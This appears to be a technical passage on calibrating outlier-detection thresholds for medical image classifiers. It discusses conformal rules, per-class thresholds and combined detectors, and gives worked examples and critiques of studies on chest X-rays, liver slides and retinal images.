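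These minimums are far too low for a stable threshold, particularly at the 99th percentile. Bates and colleagues show that the spread of the false-alarm rate, relative to its target, shrinks roughly as 1/√(nα). A 1% target therefore needs five times as many images as a 5% target for the same relative precision, for example 2,000 instead of 400. Even with 1,600 calibration images, a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate has about a 3% chance of producing a rate above 1.5%.

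The stricter threshold in the table works for one target chosen in advance. A team that prefers to look at the whole range of thresholds before deciding can use the calibration-conditional p-values of Bates and colleagues, which hold for all thresholds at once, with a confidence level that the team sets. With 1,000 calibration images and 90% confidence, one version of their method raises an ordinary conformal p-value from 0.025 to 0.038, and the smallest possible value from 0.001 to 0.0046. The same method puts an upper limit on the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and this limit remains valid even if the team plots it before choosing a threshold.

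### Setting a threshold for a batch

A department that screens images in batches, for example overnight, can instead control the share of false alarms among the flagged images. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values can be used for this with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method for running many statistical tests at once. For a batch of m images, the procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most rα/m. It then flags the r images with the smallest p-values. On average, at most a share α of the flags will be false alarms, provided that the ordinary images are independent of one another and of the calibration set.

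The threshold now depends on the other images in the batch. If the batch has 400 images and the department accepts 10% false alarms among its flags, a single outlier needs a p-value of 0.00025 or less, which requires at least 3,999 calibration images. If ten outliers all score above every calibration image, each needs a p-value of only 0.0025 or less, so 399 calibration images are enough. The procedure therefore suits departments that have large calibration sets or expect several outliers per batch. Its guarantee again holds on average over calibration sets.

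### The rule on real chest X-rays

Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026), in *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, used the conformal rule on chest X-rays from the NIH collection, a large public US dataset. Their detector is meant to catch X-rays made by image generators, which are not the outliers a hospital usually worries about, but the calibration works the same way. They took one X-ray per patient and used separate images to fit the detector, choose its settings, set the threshold and test the result. With 3,000 calibration images and a 5% target, the detector flagged 110 of 2,297 genuine test images, or 4.8%. This is well within the standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, which accounts for the sizes of both the calibration and test sets.

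Two other detectors in the same study were further from the expected 5%. One used six simple pixel statistics and flagged 50 of the 2,297 genuine images, or 2.2%. Another, trained on the output of a different generator, flagged 165, or 7.2%. Both rates are more than three standard errors from 5%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. One possible cause is that the calibration and test images came from different parts of the collection's official split, which may contain different mixes of patients. If so, exchangeability can fail within a single collection, and whether this changes the share of images flagged depends on what the score measures. Exchangeability can fail badly between collections. The main detector's threshold flagged 59.4% of genuine X-rays from another source.

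Shahriyar and colleagues also warn against the common mistake of reading the p-value as the probability that an image is ordinary. A p-value of 0.03 means that about 3% of calibration images look at least as suspicious as the image being tested. The probability that the image is ordinary also depends on how common outliers are and how they score.

### Several images from one patient

A calibration set can contain many images but few patients. Suppose a team calibrates on 400 video frames, 40 from each of 10 patients, and all frames from one patient get nearly the same score. At a 5% target, the conformal rule sets the threshold at the 20th-highest score. The 40 highest scores all come from one patient, so the threshold is effectively that patient's score. A new patient has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding it, so the average false-alarm rate is 9.1% instead of the 5% target.

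Less extreme cases mainly make the threshold less certain. For example, 400 images might come from 40 patients, ten each. If exceeding the threshold has a correlation of 0.5 between two images of the same patient, the standard error of the share of images above the threshold is about 2.6 percentage points, compared with 1.1 if all the images were independent. The 400 images then give about as much precision as 73 independent ones.

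The simplest remedy is to use one image per patient, as Shahriyar and colleagues did. If a hospital acts on whole examinations, it can calculate one score per examination, such as the highest image score, and calibrate the threshold on those scores. To estimate uncertainty, a medical team can resample whole patients, as *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* resamples whole measurement runs instead of single measurements. These methods all require patient identifiers. The public MRI collection that Gupta and Monga used has 12,064 images and no identifiers, so they could not verify that the training and test sets contain different patients.

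### Outliers hidden in the calibration set

A calibration set taken from hospital records may contain a few unnoticed outliers, which usually raise the threshold. Suppose 8 of 400 calibration images are mistagged knee X-rays with very high scores. The conformal threshold for a 5% target is still the 20th-highest score, but 8 of the 20 highest scores come from the knee X-rays. The threshold is therefore the 12th-highest of the 392 ordinary scores, and the average false-alarm rate is 12/393, or 3.1%. In the worked example, this raises the threshold from about 1.65 to 1.87, and the detector misses 81% of the unseen disease instead of 74%.

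Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured this effect on everyday photographs. They used CIFAR-10 as the ordinary images and six other collections as outliers, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. With a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the actual rate fell to 0.8%, 0.5% and 0.4% when hidden outliers made up 1%, 3% and 5% of the calibration set. At 5% contamination, removing every hidden outlier would have nearly doubled the number of outliers detected. The damage is greatest when the target false-alarm rate is smaller than the share of hidden outliers, because the outliers then occupy most of the top scores that determine the threshold.

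Hidden outliers that score low have the opposite effect, but a small number of them does little harm. If the same set of 400 contains 8 such outliers, the threshold is the 20th-highest of the 392 ordinary scores, and the false-alarm rate rises only to 5.1%.

Deleting the highest scores without checking the images removes unusual ordinary images as well as outliers. In the knee example, if the team deletes the top 20 images unchecked, it removes 8 knee X-rays and the 12 highest-scoring ordinary images, and the recalculated threshold gives false alarms on 7.9% of ordinary images. Bashari and colleagues found the same problem when they deleted as many top scores as there were hidden outliers. The false-alarm rate rose to between 1.7% and 3.6%, against a target of 1%. It is safer for a person to look at the highest-scoring images and remove only the real outliers.

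Whoever selects the calibration images needs a clear definition of an outlier. Hong and colleagues count a chest X-ray with an implant as an outlier if the training images contain no implants. If they do, a chest X-ray with a pacemaker is an ordinary image and belongs in the calibration set, however high it scores. Removing such images would lower the threshold and produce more false alarms on patients with pacemakers.

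### Calibrating on images that fitted the detector

The guarantee also fails if the developer sets the threshold on the images used to fit the detector, since these score lower than new ones. The clearest example is nearest-neighbour distance, where a stored image is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero.

Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026) give an example from audio in *SECURE-AI*. They started with a finished classifier that detects coughs in recordings but often mistakes speech for coughing. To catch these mistakes, they measured the Mahalanobis distance of each detection from a reference group of correctly detected coughs, and rejected detections that were too far away. The correctly detected coughs correspond to ordinary images.

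They split 24,322 recordings into a validation half and a test half. They used the validation half as the reference group, computed its mean and covariance, and set the threshold at 39.5, which gave the best F1 score on that half. F1 combines precision, the share of accepted detections that are real coughs, with recall, the share of real coughs that the system keeps.

| At a threshold of 39.5 | Validation half | Test half |
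|---|---|---|
| F1 | 82.0% | 34.3% |
| Precision | 96.8% | 88.6% |
| Recall | 71.1% | 21.3% |
| Mean distance of correctly detected coughs | 30.8 | 44.7 |

The threshold was far too low for new recordings. The average distance of correctly detected coughs in the test half was above it, so the system rejected most of the real coughs. The distance score still separated false detections from correct ones in the test half, with an AUROC of 0.86.

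Solkhan and colleagues attribute the drop to the reference group. They also conclude from it that thresholds don't transfer even between two halves of one dataset, which goes too far. Both halves came from the same collection and had about the same share of coughs, so a real difference between them is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

The reuse of the validation half can explain most of it. For n reference points with d normally distributed features, the average squared distance of new points is

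(n + 1)/(n − d − 2)

times that of the reference points themselves. The test half had 1,899 correctly detected coughs, and the validation half probably had a similar number. One common version of the network type they used, MobileNetV3, has 960 features. With n = 1,900 and d = 960, the ratio is about 2.0, which makes the distances themselves about 1.4 times as large. The measured increase, from 30.8 to 44.7, is a factor of 1.45. This is only a rough check, because real features aren't normally distributed and the network may have had a different number of them.

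By the formula, the problem is worse when there are fewer reference images per feature. With 100 features, the average squared distance of new images is only 1% larger if there are 10,000 reference images, so reusing them would barely matter, but it doubles if there are 200. Medical collections are often small and networks often have hundreds of features, so the second case is likely to be more common. Setting the threshold on a separate calibration set avoids the problem.

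## Separate thresholds for each class, and several detectors combined

A 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all ordinary images, and some groups of patients can have a much higher rate. Suppose 95% of a department's ordinary X-rays show healthy lungs and 5% show a rare disease that the classifier was trained to recognise. The healthy X-rays have a mean score of 0. Those with the rare disease have a mean score of 2.5, perhaps because the training set contained few examples of it. Scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.1 gives 5% false alarms overall, but it flags 1.8% of the healthy X-rays and 66% of those with the rare disease. Among 400 ordinary X-rays, there are about 20 false alarms, and 13 of them come from the 20 patients with the rare disease.

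The overall rate also changes with the mix of patients. If the rare disease rises from 5% to 15% of ordinary X-rays, the same threshold flags 11% of them, although neither group's scores have changed. In *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this on everyday photographs. They set one threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate, then simulated thousands of random class mixes. The rate typically moved by about one percentage point, and it varied more when the mix changed more.

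Their remedy is a separate threshold for each class, set at the 95th percentile of the scores of ordinary images that the classifier assigns to that class. The rule has to use the predicted class because the true class of a new image is unknown. In the example, the thresholds become 1.645 for healthy lungs and 4.145 for the rare disease. Each class then has a 5% false-alarm rate whatever the mix of the two, provided the classifier can tell them apart. If it often confuses them, a change in the mix changes which images each threshold is applied to, and the false-alarm rates drift again.

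Separate thresholds for each class need little extra tuning, since one chosen percentile determines all of them. Developers still usually prefer a single threshold for all classes because it is easier to tune, according to *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025), which applies class thresholds to images of plankton.

### Known and unknown lesions in mouse livers

The difference can be large in medical images. In *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026) screened microscope slides of mouse liver for drug damage, using data from 742 slides and 44 animal studies. They adapted DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, to label each pixel as healthy tissue, one of eight known lesion types, or an area without tissue. The detector flags a pixel as unknown if its Mahalanobis distance from the average of its predicted class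 exceeds the threshold.

A single threshold that accepted 99% of all pixels worked for healthy tissue but rejected a large share of several known lesions. Healthy tissue made up 74% of the 2.1 billion annotated pixels in the training and validation sets, while microsteatosis (tiny fat droplets in liver cells) and ballooning (swollen liver cells) together made up 0.6%. If every pixel counts equally, a threshold could reject every pixel of both lesions and still accept 99% of pixels overall.

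Graf and colleagues therefore set a threshold for each predicted class. They tested both rules on slides from studies they had kept out of training and validation. The outliers were apoptosis (the programmed death of single cells) and artefacts such as blur and folded tissue.

| Result on the test set | One threshold, accepting 98.6% of all pixels | Class thresholds, each accepting 99.6% |
|---|---|---|
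| Known lesions flagged as unknown | 28.1% | 3.6% |
| Healthy tissue flagged as unknown | 0.07% | 0.09% |
| Outliers labelled as a known lesion | 0.7% | 10.5% |
| Outliers labelled as healthy | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Separate thresholds for each class cut the false alarms on known lesions by a factor of almost eight, but raised the miss rate from about 1% to 10.6%. Graf and colleagues consider this a good trade because known lesions are probably more common than unknown ones, and because they mainly want to avoid labeling any lesion as healthy. An unknown lesion mislabeled as a known one still reaches the pathologist. The trade would look worse in a hospital that manually checks only flagged images.

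The change isn't due only to separate thresholds, because the class rule was also stricter about what it flagged. For each rule, the team chose the percentile that gave the fewest false alarms on healthy tissue while labelling at most 0.25% of lesions as healthy in the validation set. The resulting class thresholds rejected 0.4% of the pixels used to set them, and the single threshold rejected 1.4%. The energy score allows a fairer comparison, because both rules accepted 99.8%. With that score, class thresholds raised the flags on known lesions from 2.1% to 2.7% and reduced missed outliers from 46.0% to 40.2%. At equal percentiles, class thresholds redistribute the flags between classes, and the direction depends on the score.

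The team also set the thresholds on the combined training and validation data, which included the pixels used to fit the detector. This may be one reason why the class thresholds flagged 3.6% of known lesions in the test set instead of the intended 0.4%, and differences between the animal studies may be another. The miss rate is also uncertain because it comes from 78 outlined regions. Artefacts account for about 85% of the outlier pixels, so the rate is weak evidence of how often the detector misses apoptosis, the harder outlier type to detect.

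### Two costs of class thresholds

Dividing the calibration set by class leaves some classes with very few images. Almughamisi, Abosamra and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness*, trained a chest X-ray classifier on VinBigData, a public collection of 15,000 X-rays with 15 labels. Their validation set has 1,506 X-rays, of which 1,061 are labelled "no finding", 19 show atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and 10 show pneumothorax (air around the lung). They didn't use class thresholds in their outlier detector, but setting one for pneumothorax with this validation set would mean relying on those 10 X-rays.

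The conformal rule needs 99 images for a 1% target, and seven of the 15 labels have fewer. Pneumothorax doesn't even have the 19 needed for a 5% target. Atelectasis has just enough for 5%, but its threshold would be its single highest score, and the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 0.3% to 15%. A team may not notice the problem, because software will return a "99th percentile" even for ten images. The team can pool rare classes with similar scores, or keep the overall threshold for them and accept more false alarms.

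Counting pixels can hide the same shortage. Graf and colleagues set the threshold using 10 million pixels of ballooning, but these came from 389 outlined regions, and neighbouring pixels look alike. If each region counted as one observation, the top 0.4% would be one or two regions.

The other drawback of class thresholds is that the detector can miss more outliers. An outlier has no correct class, so the detector uses the threshold of whichever class the classifier assigns it to. The X-rays of the wrong body part from the earlier example have a mean score of 4, and the single threshold of 2.1 misses 3% of them. With class thresholds, the detector misses 0.9% of those that the classifier calls healthy but 56% of those that it calls the rare disease, because that class has a threshold of 4.145. The detector could miss apoptosis in the liver slides in the same way, since apoptosis resembles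 the known classes of necrosis (tissue death) and mitosis (cell division).

### Any detector or all of them

A team can also run several detectors on the same image. Suppose it has four, each with its threshold set for 5% false alarms, and it flags an image if any of them does. If all four flag the same ordinary images, the combined false-alarm rate is 5%. If they never flag the same one, it is 20%. If they are independent, it is

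1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%.

In a department with 400 ordinary X-rays a day, that means 74 false alarms instead of 20.

If all four detectors must instead flag the image, the false-alarm rate can't exceed 5%, and with independent detectors it is 0.05⁴, or about six in a million. But the rule misses any outlier that even one detector fails to flag. Almughamisi and colleagues describe a foot X-ray that their classifier labelled "no finding". Only three of the four scores crossed their thresholds, so the rule would have missed this image.

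Comparing the two rules is fair only if both have the same overall false-alarm rate. With four independent detectors and a combined rate of 5%, each detector may flag 1.3% of ordinary images if one flag is enough, or 47% if all four must agree. The table gives the share of outliers caught when every detector's scores on ordinary images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Rule, at 5% false alarms overall | Outliers that raise all four scores by 1 | Outliers that raise one score by 4 |
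|---|---|---|
| Any detector flags | 37% | 96% |
| All detectors flag | 46% | 11% |
| Sum of the four scores | 64% | 64% |

The best rule therefore depends on the outliers. Adding the scores works well when they all rise together, but it can fail completely when they don't. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an outlier that raises one score by 1 and lowers another by 1. The sum stays the same on average, so the detector flags outliers no more often than in-distribution images. If a hospital doesn't know what outliers to expect, it is safer to flag an image when any one detector does, provided the hospital controls the overall false-alarm rate.

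### Setting the threshold on the combined decision

The simplest way to control the overall false-alarm rate is to divide the target by the number of detectors. With four detectors and a 5% target, each gets 1.25%, which requires at least 79 calibration images. The combined rate then averages at most 5%, however much the detectors' false alarms overlap. If they overlap heavily, though, the combined rate can be as low as 1.25%, and the detectors miss outliers that a lower threshold would have caught.

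It is more efficient to treat the combination as a single detector:

1. Use one set of ordinary images to convert each detector's score into a p-value. This puts distances, energies and probabilities on the same scale.
2. For each image in a separate calibration set, keep the smallest of the four p-values and use 1 minus that value as the combined score. (If all detectors must agree, use the largest p-value instead.)
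3. Apply the conformal rule to the combined scores.

The calibration images show how much the detectors overlap, so no assumption about the overlap is needed. For hospitals that want more than an average guarantee, *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) finds a stricter cutoff by numerical search, for example one that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% with 90% confidence.

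Fisher's method, which *CODiT* (2022) uses for time-series data, multiplies the p-values and compares the product with what chance would produce if they were independent. Scores from one network on the same image are rarely independent. In the extreme case of four identical detectors, a 5% target gives 14% false alarms. A team can still use the product as a combined score if it sets the threshold on calibration images instead of relying on the formula.

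Magesh and colleagues offer a rule that allows for any dependence between the scores. It sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and flags the image if, for any i, the i-th smallest is at most

αi / (K · C), where C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).

The sum in C allows for dependence between the scores, and ε is a safety margin for the randomness of the calibration set. With four scores, a 5% target and ε = 1, the cutoffs are 0.3%, 0.6%, 0.9% and 1.2%. One very small p-value is enough to flag an image, and so are four moderately small ones. The method needs a large calibration set. With fewer than 333 calibration images, a single score can't trigger a flag on its own, and the full guarantee requires more images than that.

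The tests of the rule used everyday photographs, with 5,000 calibration images and up to 11 scores. On one network, with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary images and a 10% false-alarm rate, the combination detected 97.0% to 98.0% of the outliers in each of four collections. Energy alone detected 73% to 81%, and the Mahalanobis distance alone 83% to 91%. On another network, energy detected 42% to 97%, and the combination 95% to 98%. The main benefit was that no collection of outliers went undetected by all the scores. These were all far outliers by medical standards, such as house numbers and indoor scenes.

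### Four scores on chest X-rays

Almughamisi and colleagues flagged an X-ray if any one of four scores from their chest X-ray classifier crossed its threshold. The scores were 1 minus the highest probability, the average entropy (uncertainty) of the 15 outputs, energy, and a simplified Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between features. They set each threshold to let 95% of 400 validation X-rays through. They tested the system on 400 chest X-rays and 400 limb X-rays from a public fracture collection.

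| Score | AUROC | Chest X-rays flagged, of 400, when the score catches 95% of limbs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.964 | 49 |
| Entropy | 0.965 | 34 |
| Energy | 0.966 | 62 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.991 | 7 |

The combined rule flagged 14 of the 400 chest X-rays, a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, and missed none of the limbs.

The 3.5% is surprisingly low, since four thresholds at 5% should give between 5% and 20%. Both groups of 400 chest X-rays came from the same validation set, and the paper doesn't state that they were separate. But they can't have been identical, because each threshold flags 20 of the 400 calibration images, so the combined rule would have flagged at least 20 of them, not 14.

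The groups may have overlapped partly or not at all. If they were separate, chance could explain 14 flags from a single detector, which would flag 20 on average with a standard deviation of about 6. For the four-detector rule, chance is an explanation only if all four scores flag nearly the same chest X-rays. That is plausible for the three scores computed from the same 15 outputs, but less so for the Mahalanobis distance, which uses the features. The team also used the validation set to choose the final version of the classifier. The 3,010 X-rays in the test set would have given a cleaner estimate.

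The system missed none of the 400 limb X-rays, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 0.9% for similar images. This is good evidence that it can stop a mistagged foot or hand, although the limb X-rays come from a different collection, and differences in image preparation may have made them easier to spot. The test did not measure the miss rate for an unseen lung disease or a badly exposed chest X-ray.

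It also doesn't show that four scores are better than one. The Mahalanobis distance alone detects 95% of the limb images with 7 false alarms, so the other three scores can add at most 20 more. To test whether those three help with near outliers, the team could leave one of the 14 abnormalities out of training and measure how often each score flags it.

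## Setting the threshold from the classifier's own mistakes

Rules that use only ordinary images fix the false-alarm rate but leave the miss rate unknown. A developer who has no outliers can get some idea of the miss rate from images the classifier got wrong. Almost every labelled validation set contains some, and the classifier tends to be unsure of them, as it often is of outliers. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) showed that correctly classified images tend to get a higher maximum softmax probability than either misclassified images or outliers. A threshold that separates a classifier's mistakes from its correct answers may therefore catch outliers too. Unlike the percentile rule, this method requires someone to diagnose every validation image.

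### The idea in 2018

DeVries and Taylor tested this in 2018, in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*. They gave an image classifier a second output, a confidence c between 0 and 1, and during training they replaced its predicted probabilities p with

p′ = c·p + (1 − c)·y,

where y is the correct answer. A low c mixes the correct answer into the prediction and so reduces the training error, but a penalty based on −log c makes low values costly. Training therefore lowers c mainly for images that the network would otherwise get wrong. The outlier score is 1 − c.

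They set the threshold in two ways. The first minimised the average of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate on real outliers, which were photographs of other objects and scenes. The second did the same with misclassified CIFAR-10 photographs in place of the outliers. The table shows this average for both thresholds on the real outliers.

| Network | Maximum softmax, set on outliers | Maximum softmax, set on mistakes | Learned confidence, set on outliers | Learned confidence, set on mistakes |
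|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 11.6% | 11.8% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| WideResNet | 12.4% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| VGG13 | 11.7% | 12.3% | 9.1% | 10.8% |

Setting the threshold from the classifier's mistakes instead of real outliers raised the average error by 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points. In every test the resulting threshold flagged more images than the best threshold for real outliers, so DeVries and Taylor call mistakes a "conservative proxy". The whole increase in error therefore comes from false alarms. DenseNet with learned confidence produced at least 3.6 more of them per 100 ordinary images. But bedrooms and churches are easy outliers by medical standards, and the result doesn't show that the threshold would be equally conservative with an unseen disease.

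### From evidence to a flag in the retinal model UIOS

UIOS, short for "uncertainty-inspired open set", applies the idea to photographs of the back of the eye. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Uncertainty-inspired open set learning for retinal anomaly identification*. They trained it on 6,016 photographs in nine classes: normal eyes and eight conditions such as glaucoma and diabetic retinopathy. Its score is the evidential uncertainty introduced earlier, which it computes as follows:

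1. ResNet-50, a standard image network, outputs one number per class. The function log(1 + eˣ) turns each number into a positive amount of evidence eₖ.
2. Adding 1 gives αₖ = eₖ + 1. These nine values are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of nine class probabilities is. More evidence makes the distribution narrower.
3. With S as the sum of the αₖ, the probability of class k is αₖ/S and the uncertainty is u = K/S, where K is the number of classes.
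4. The model flags the image for an ophthalmologist if u reaches the threshold.

Suppose a photograph yields 90 units of evidence for diabetic retinopathy and almost none for the other classes. S is then 99, the probability of diabetic retinopathy is 91/99, or 92%, and u is 9/99, or 0.09. With only 40 units of evidence, the probability is still 84%, but u rises to 0.18. Wang and colleagues' threshold of 0.1158 corresponds to about 69 units of evidence in total.

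The score doesn't depend on how the evidence is divided between classes. If two diseases get 45 units each, u is again 0.09 and the image passes, even though the classifier gives each disease a probability of only 46%. The training procedure penalises evidence for wrong classes, which should make such cases less common.

### Counting a caught mistake twice

To set the threshold, Wang and colleagues ran the model on 2,008 validation images and treated its mistakes as the positive class. The true-positive rate (TPR) is then the share of mistakes that the threshold flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of correctly classified images that it flags. They chose the threshold with the highest value of

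2 × TPR − FPR.

The formula is a variant of Youden's index, J = TPR − FPR, which statisticians have long used to choose a cutoff for a medical test. DeVries and Taylor in effect used the ordinary index, because their average error, (1 − J)/2, is lowest where J is highest. Lowering the threshold raises J as long as it flags more than one extra percentage point of mistakes for each extra point of correct images. The factor of 2 in the UIOS formula reduces that requirement to half a point, so the formula gives the same threshold or a lower one.

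The running chest X-ray example shows the size of the difference. Suppose the mean score is 0 for correctly classified X-rays and 2 for misclassified ones. As before, the mean is 1 for the unseen disease and 4 for the wrong body part, and every standard deviation is 1.

| Rule | Threshold | Correct images flagged | Mistakes caught | Unseen disease caught | Wrong body part caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
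| TPR − FPR | 1.00 | 16% | 84% | 50% | 99.87% |
| 2 × TPR − FPR | 0.65 | 26% | 91% | 64% | 99.96% |

Neither rule lets a department decide in advance how many images it will have to check. That number depends on the formula and on how well the score separates mistakes from correct answers.

A good classifier also leaves few mistakes to work with. The internal test set of UIOS had about as many images as its validation set. It contained 34 mistakes that the threshold flagged and, judging by the model's accuracy on the rest, perhaps ten that it didn't. If the validation set was similar, about 45 mistakes determined the threshold, and the TPR at the chosen point has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. With so few mistakes, catching one more justifies flagging up to 87 more correctly classified images. A few wrong reference diagnoses among those 45 could also shift the threshold noticeably,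 because the formula counts a correct answer as a mistake when the reference diagnosis is wrong.

### What one threshold flagged

Wang and colleagues applied the threshold of 0.1158 unchanged to every test set. Three of the sets contained only the nine trained classes: an internal set from the same pool of photographs as the training set, 435 photographs from the public JSIEC collection, and 3,716 photographs showing the conditions at an early stage or with ambiguous signs.

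| Image set | Flagged | Correctly classified but flagged | Mistakes among the flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test | 9.75% | 8.06% | 34 of 196 |
| Public collection | 23.22% | 15.40% | 34 of 101 |
| Early or ambiguous signs | 47.55% | 30.09% | 649 of 1,767 |

At these rates, a clinic that takes 400 photographs a day would have to check 39, 93 or 190 of them manually. The internal rate may be too favourable, because Wang and colleagues describe dividing the images at random and don't mention keeping each patient's photographs together.

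The remaining sets contained outliers.

| Outliers | Images | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen eye diseases, from the clinics that supplied the training images | 1,380 | 86.67% |
| Unseen eye diseases, public collection | 502 | 82.27% |
| Unusable photographs of the eye | 1,066 | 89.40% |
| Cross-sectional scans of the retina | 6,396 | 99.81% |
| Scans of the retina's blood vessels | 304 | 99.01% |
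| Everyday photographs | 17,125 | 96.18% |

Catching more than four in five images of unseen diseases is a good result for such difficult outliers, but each catch rate should be read alongside the false-alarm rate for images from the same source. At the training clinics, the threshold caught 87% of images of unseen diseases and flagged about 10% of ordinary images. In the public collection, it caught 82% and flagged 23% of ordinary images. Wang and colleagues also removed some categories from the public outliers (63 images, by subtraction), including cotton-wool spots and laser scars, to avoid confusion between overlapping signs. Eyes with diabetic retinopathy often show these signs, so the removed images may have been among the hardest to recognise as outliers.

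The everyday photographs had a higher miss rate than the scans, and 654 of them passed with a confident retinal diagnosis. On the unseen diseases in the public collection, UIOS also did slightly worse than the entropy of a standard classifier's probabilities. But each method had its own threshold, so the catch rates alone don't show which score separates the images better.

### Higher accuracy on fewer images

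Wang and colleagues judge the threshold mainly by the F1 score on the images that pass, averaged over the nine classes.

| Image set | Standard classifier, all images | UIOS, all images | UIOS, images that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test | 92.20% | 97.29% | 99.55% |
| Public collection | 80.69% | 87.19% | 97.01% |
| Early or ambiguous signs | 64.74% | 77.15% | 91.91% |

Their abstract compares the last column with the first, so its reported gains combine the effects of a better classifier and the threshold. On the internal test set, the classifier accounts for 5.1 of the 7.4 points gained and the threshold for only 2.3. On the ambiguous images, the classifier adds 12.4 points and the threshold 14.8.

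The manual checks found the fewest mistakes per photograph where the classifier was already good. On the internal test set, ophthalmologists would check almost six photographs for each mistake they found. On the ambiguous images, they would check fewer than three per mistake, but nearly half the set in total. Even then, some diseases remained difficult, and the F1 score for age-related macular degeneration was only 76.63% on the ambiguous images that passed.

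Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the clinic does now. If ophthalmologists read every photograph, they could skip about half of the ambiguous ones, provided the clinic accepts the classifier's mistakes on those that pass. If no one reviews the classifier's work now, the same threshold adds 190 readings a day in the example above.

### Mistakes near the boundary, outliers anywhere

Many mistakes occur where two classes overlap. When DeVries and Taylor trained a network on artificial points from two classes, its confidence was low where the classes mixed and high where only one occurred. But an outlier can fall anywhere, and an unseen disease that closely resembles glaucoma may fall in the middle of the glaucoma class, where the classifier is confident. A threshold learned from mistakes then gives little protection.

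The invented example shows that the rule can set the threshold too high or too low. Youden's index for the mistakes gives a threshold of 1. The crossing points found earlier were 0.5 for the unseen disease and 2 for the wrong body part, so this threshold is too high for the first and lower than necessary for the second. In all of DeVries and Taylor's tests, the rule set a cautiously low threshold because the outliers scored higher than the mistakes did.

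Real classifiers can be even less suited to the rule. Gutbrod and colleagues tested a surgical classifier that gave higher probabilities to instruments in robotic surgery videos than to the instruments it was trained on. With maximum softmax as the score, a threshold fitted to that classifier's mistakes would probably let most of those outliers pass.

### Tumours with no correct answer

Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues report a more direct test on tissue slides in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology* (2022). They trained a network to distinguish two kinds of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. To measure uncertainty, they ran it 30 times on each small section of a slide, switching off random parts of the network each time, and took the standard deviation of the predictions. They used the ordinary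 Youden index to choose the uncertainty thresholds that separate correct from incorrect predictions, first for the sections and then for whole slides. They set these thresholds by cross-validation within the training data, holding back a different part each time, so that the validation data did not influence the choice.

They then applied the finished model to tumours from other organs. Some were adenocarcinomas or squamous cell carcinomas, the two answers the model can give, and the rest were types it could not classify correctly.

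| Slides from outside the lung | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Squamous cell carcinomas | 700 | 34.0% |
| Adenocarcinomas | 2,456 | 40.6% |
| Other tumours | 4,015 | 78.5% |

By comparison, the thresholds flagged about 18% of lung slides across the cross-validation experiments. The threshold was therefore sensitive to tumours for which the classifier had no correct label, even though none were used to set it. But 862 of them (21.5%) still passed with a confident diagnosis of the wrong cancer type.

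Whether the threshold worked well in the first two rows depends on the definition of an outlier. It did if an outlier is an image the model fails on, because the model correctly classified 99.8% of the squamous cell carcinomas and 95.2% of the adenocarcinomas that passed. But if an outlier is any slide unlike the training slides, all these tumours are outliers, and the threshold missed about 61% of the first two groups. A threshold learned from the classifier's mistakes is therefore unreliable for a laboratory that wants to catch a mislabelled slide from another organ.

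### A second retinal model

*Enhancing Diagnostic Reliability of Foundation Model with Uncertainty Estimation in OCT Images* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes FMUE, a later model from the group behind UIOS. FMUE recognises 11 conditions in optical coherence tomography (OCT) images, which are cross-sectional scans of the retina. Like UIOS, it uses evidential uncertainty, but its threshold comes from a different rule. The team removed the most uncertain validation images one at a time and recalculated the model's accuracy and the share of images showing disease among the rest. They stopped when either figure fell below its starting level. Tracking the share of diseased images keeps the model from passing too many of the diseased eyes to doctors while it handles mostly healthy ones.

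The threshold flagged 9.92% of 19,046 internal test images. Removing them raised accuracy from 96.66% to 98.62%, which means the threshold caught about 400 of 636 mistakes, or 63%. It caught 84.72% of 6,656 images with unseen diseases. Outliers therefore tended to score higher than mistakes, which agrees with DeVries and Taylor and suggests that a threshold fitted to FMUE's mistakes would be cautious. Most of FMUE's errors and high uncertainty came from boundary cases, as the argument predicts. Peng and colleagues traced them to features shared by several diseases, such as swelling that occurs in both diabetic retinopathy and blocked retinal veins.

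In the same paper, Peng and colleagues retrained UIOS on OCT scans and tested it on five public collections. In one of them, RETOUCH, UIOS flagged 11.22% of 1,738 images showing conditions it had been trained on. Excluding the flagged images raised its accuracy only from 79.46% to 82.24%, because the threshold caught only about 83 of its 357 mistakes. Mistakes on images from new equipment can therefore have much higher confidence scores than those in the validation set, so a threshold may miss them even when no unseen disease is present.

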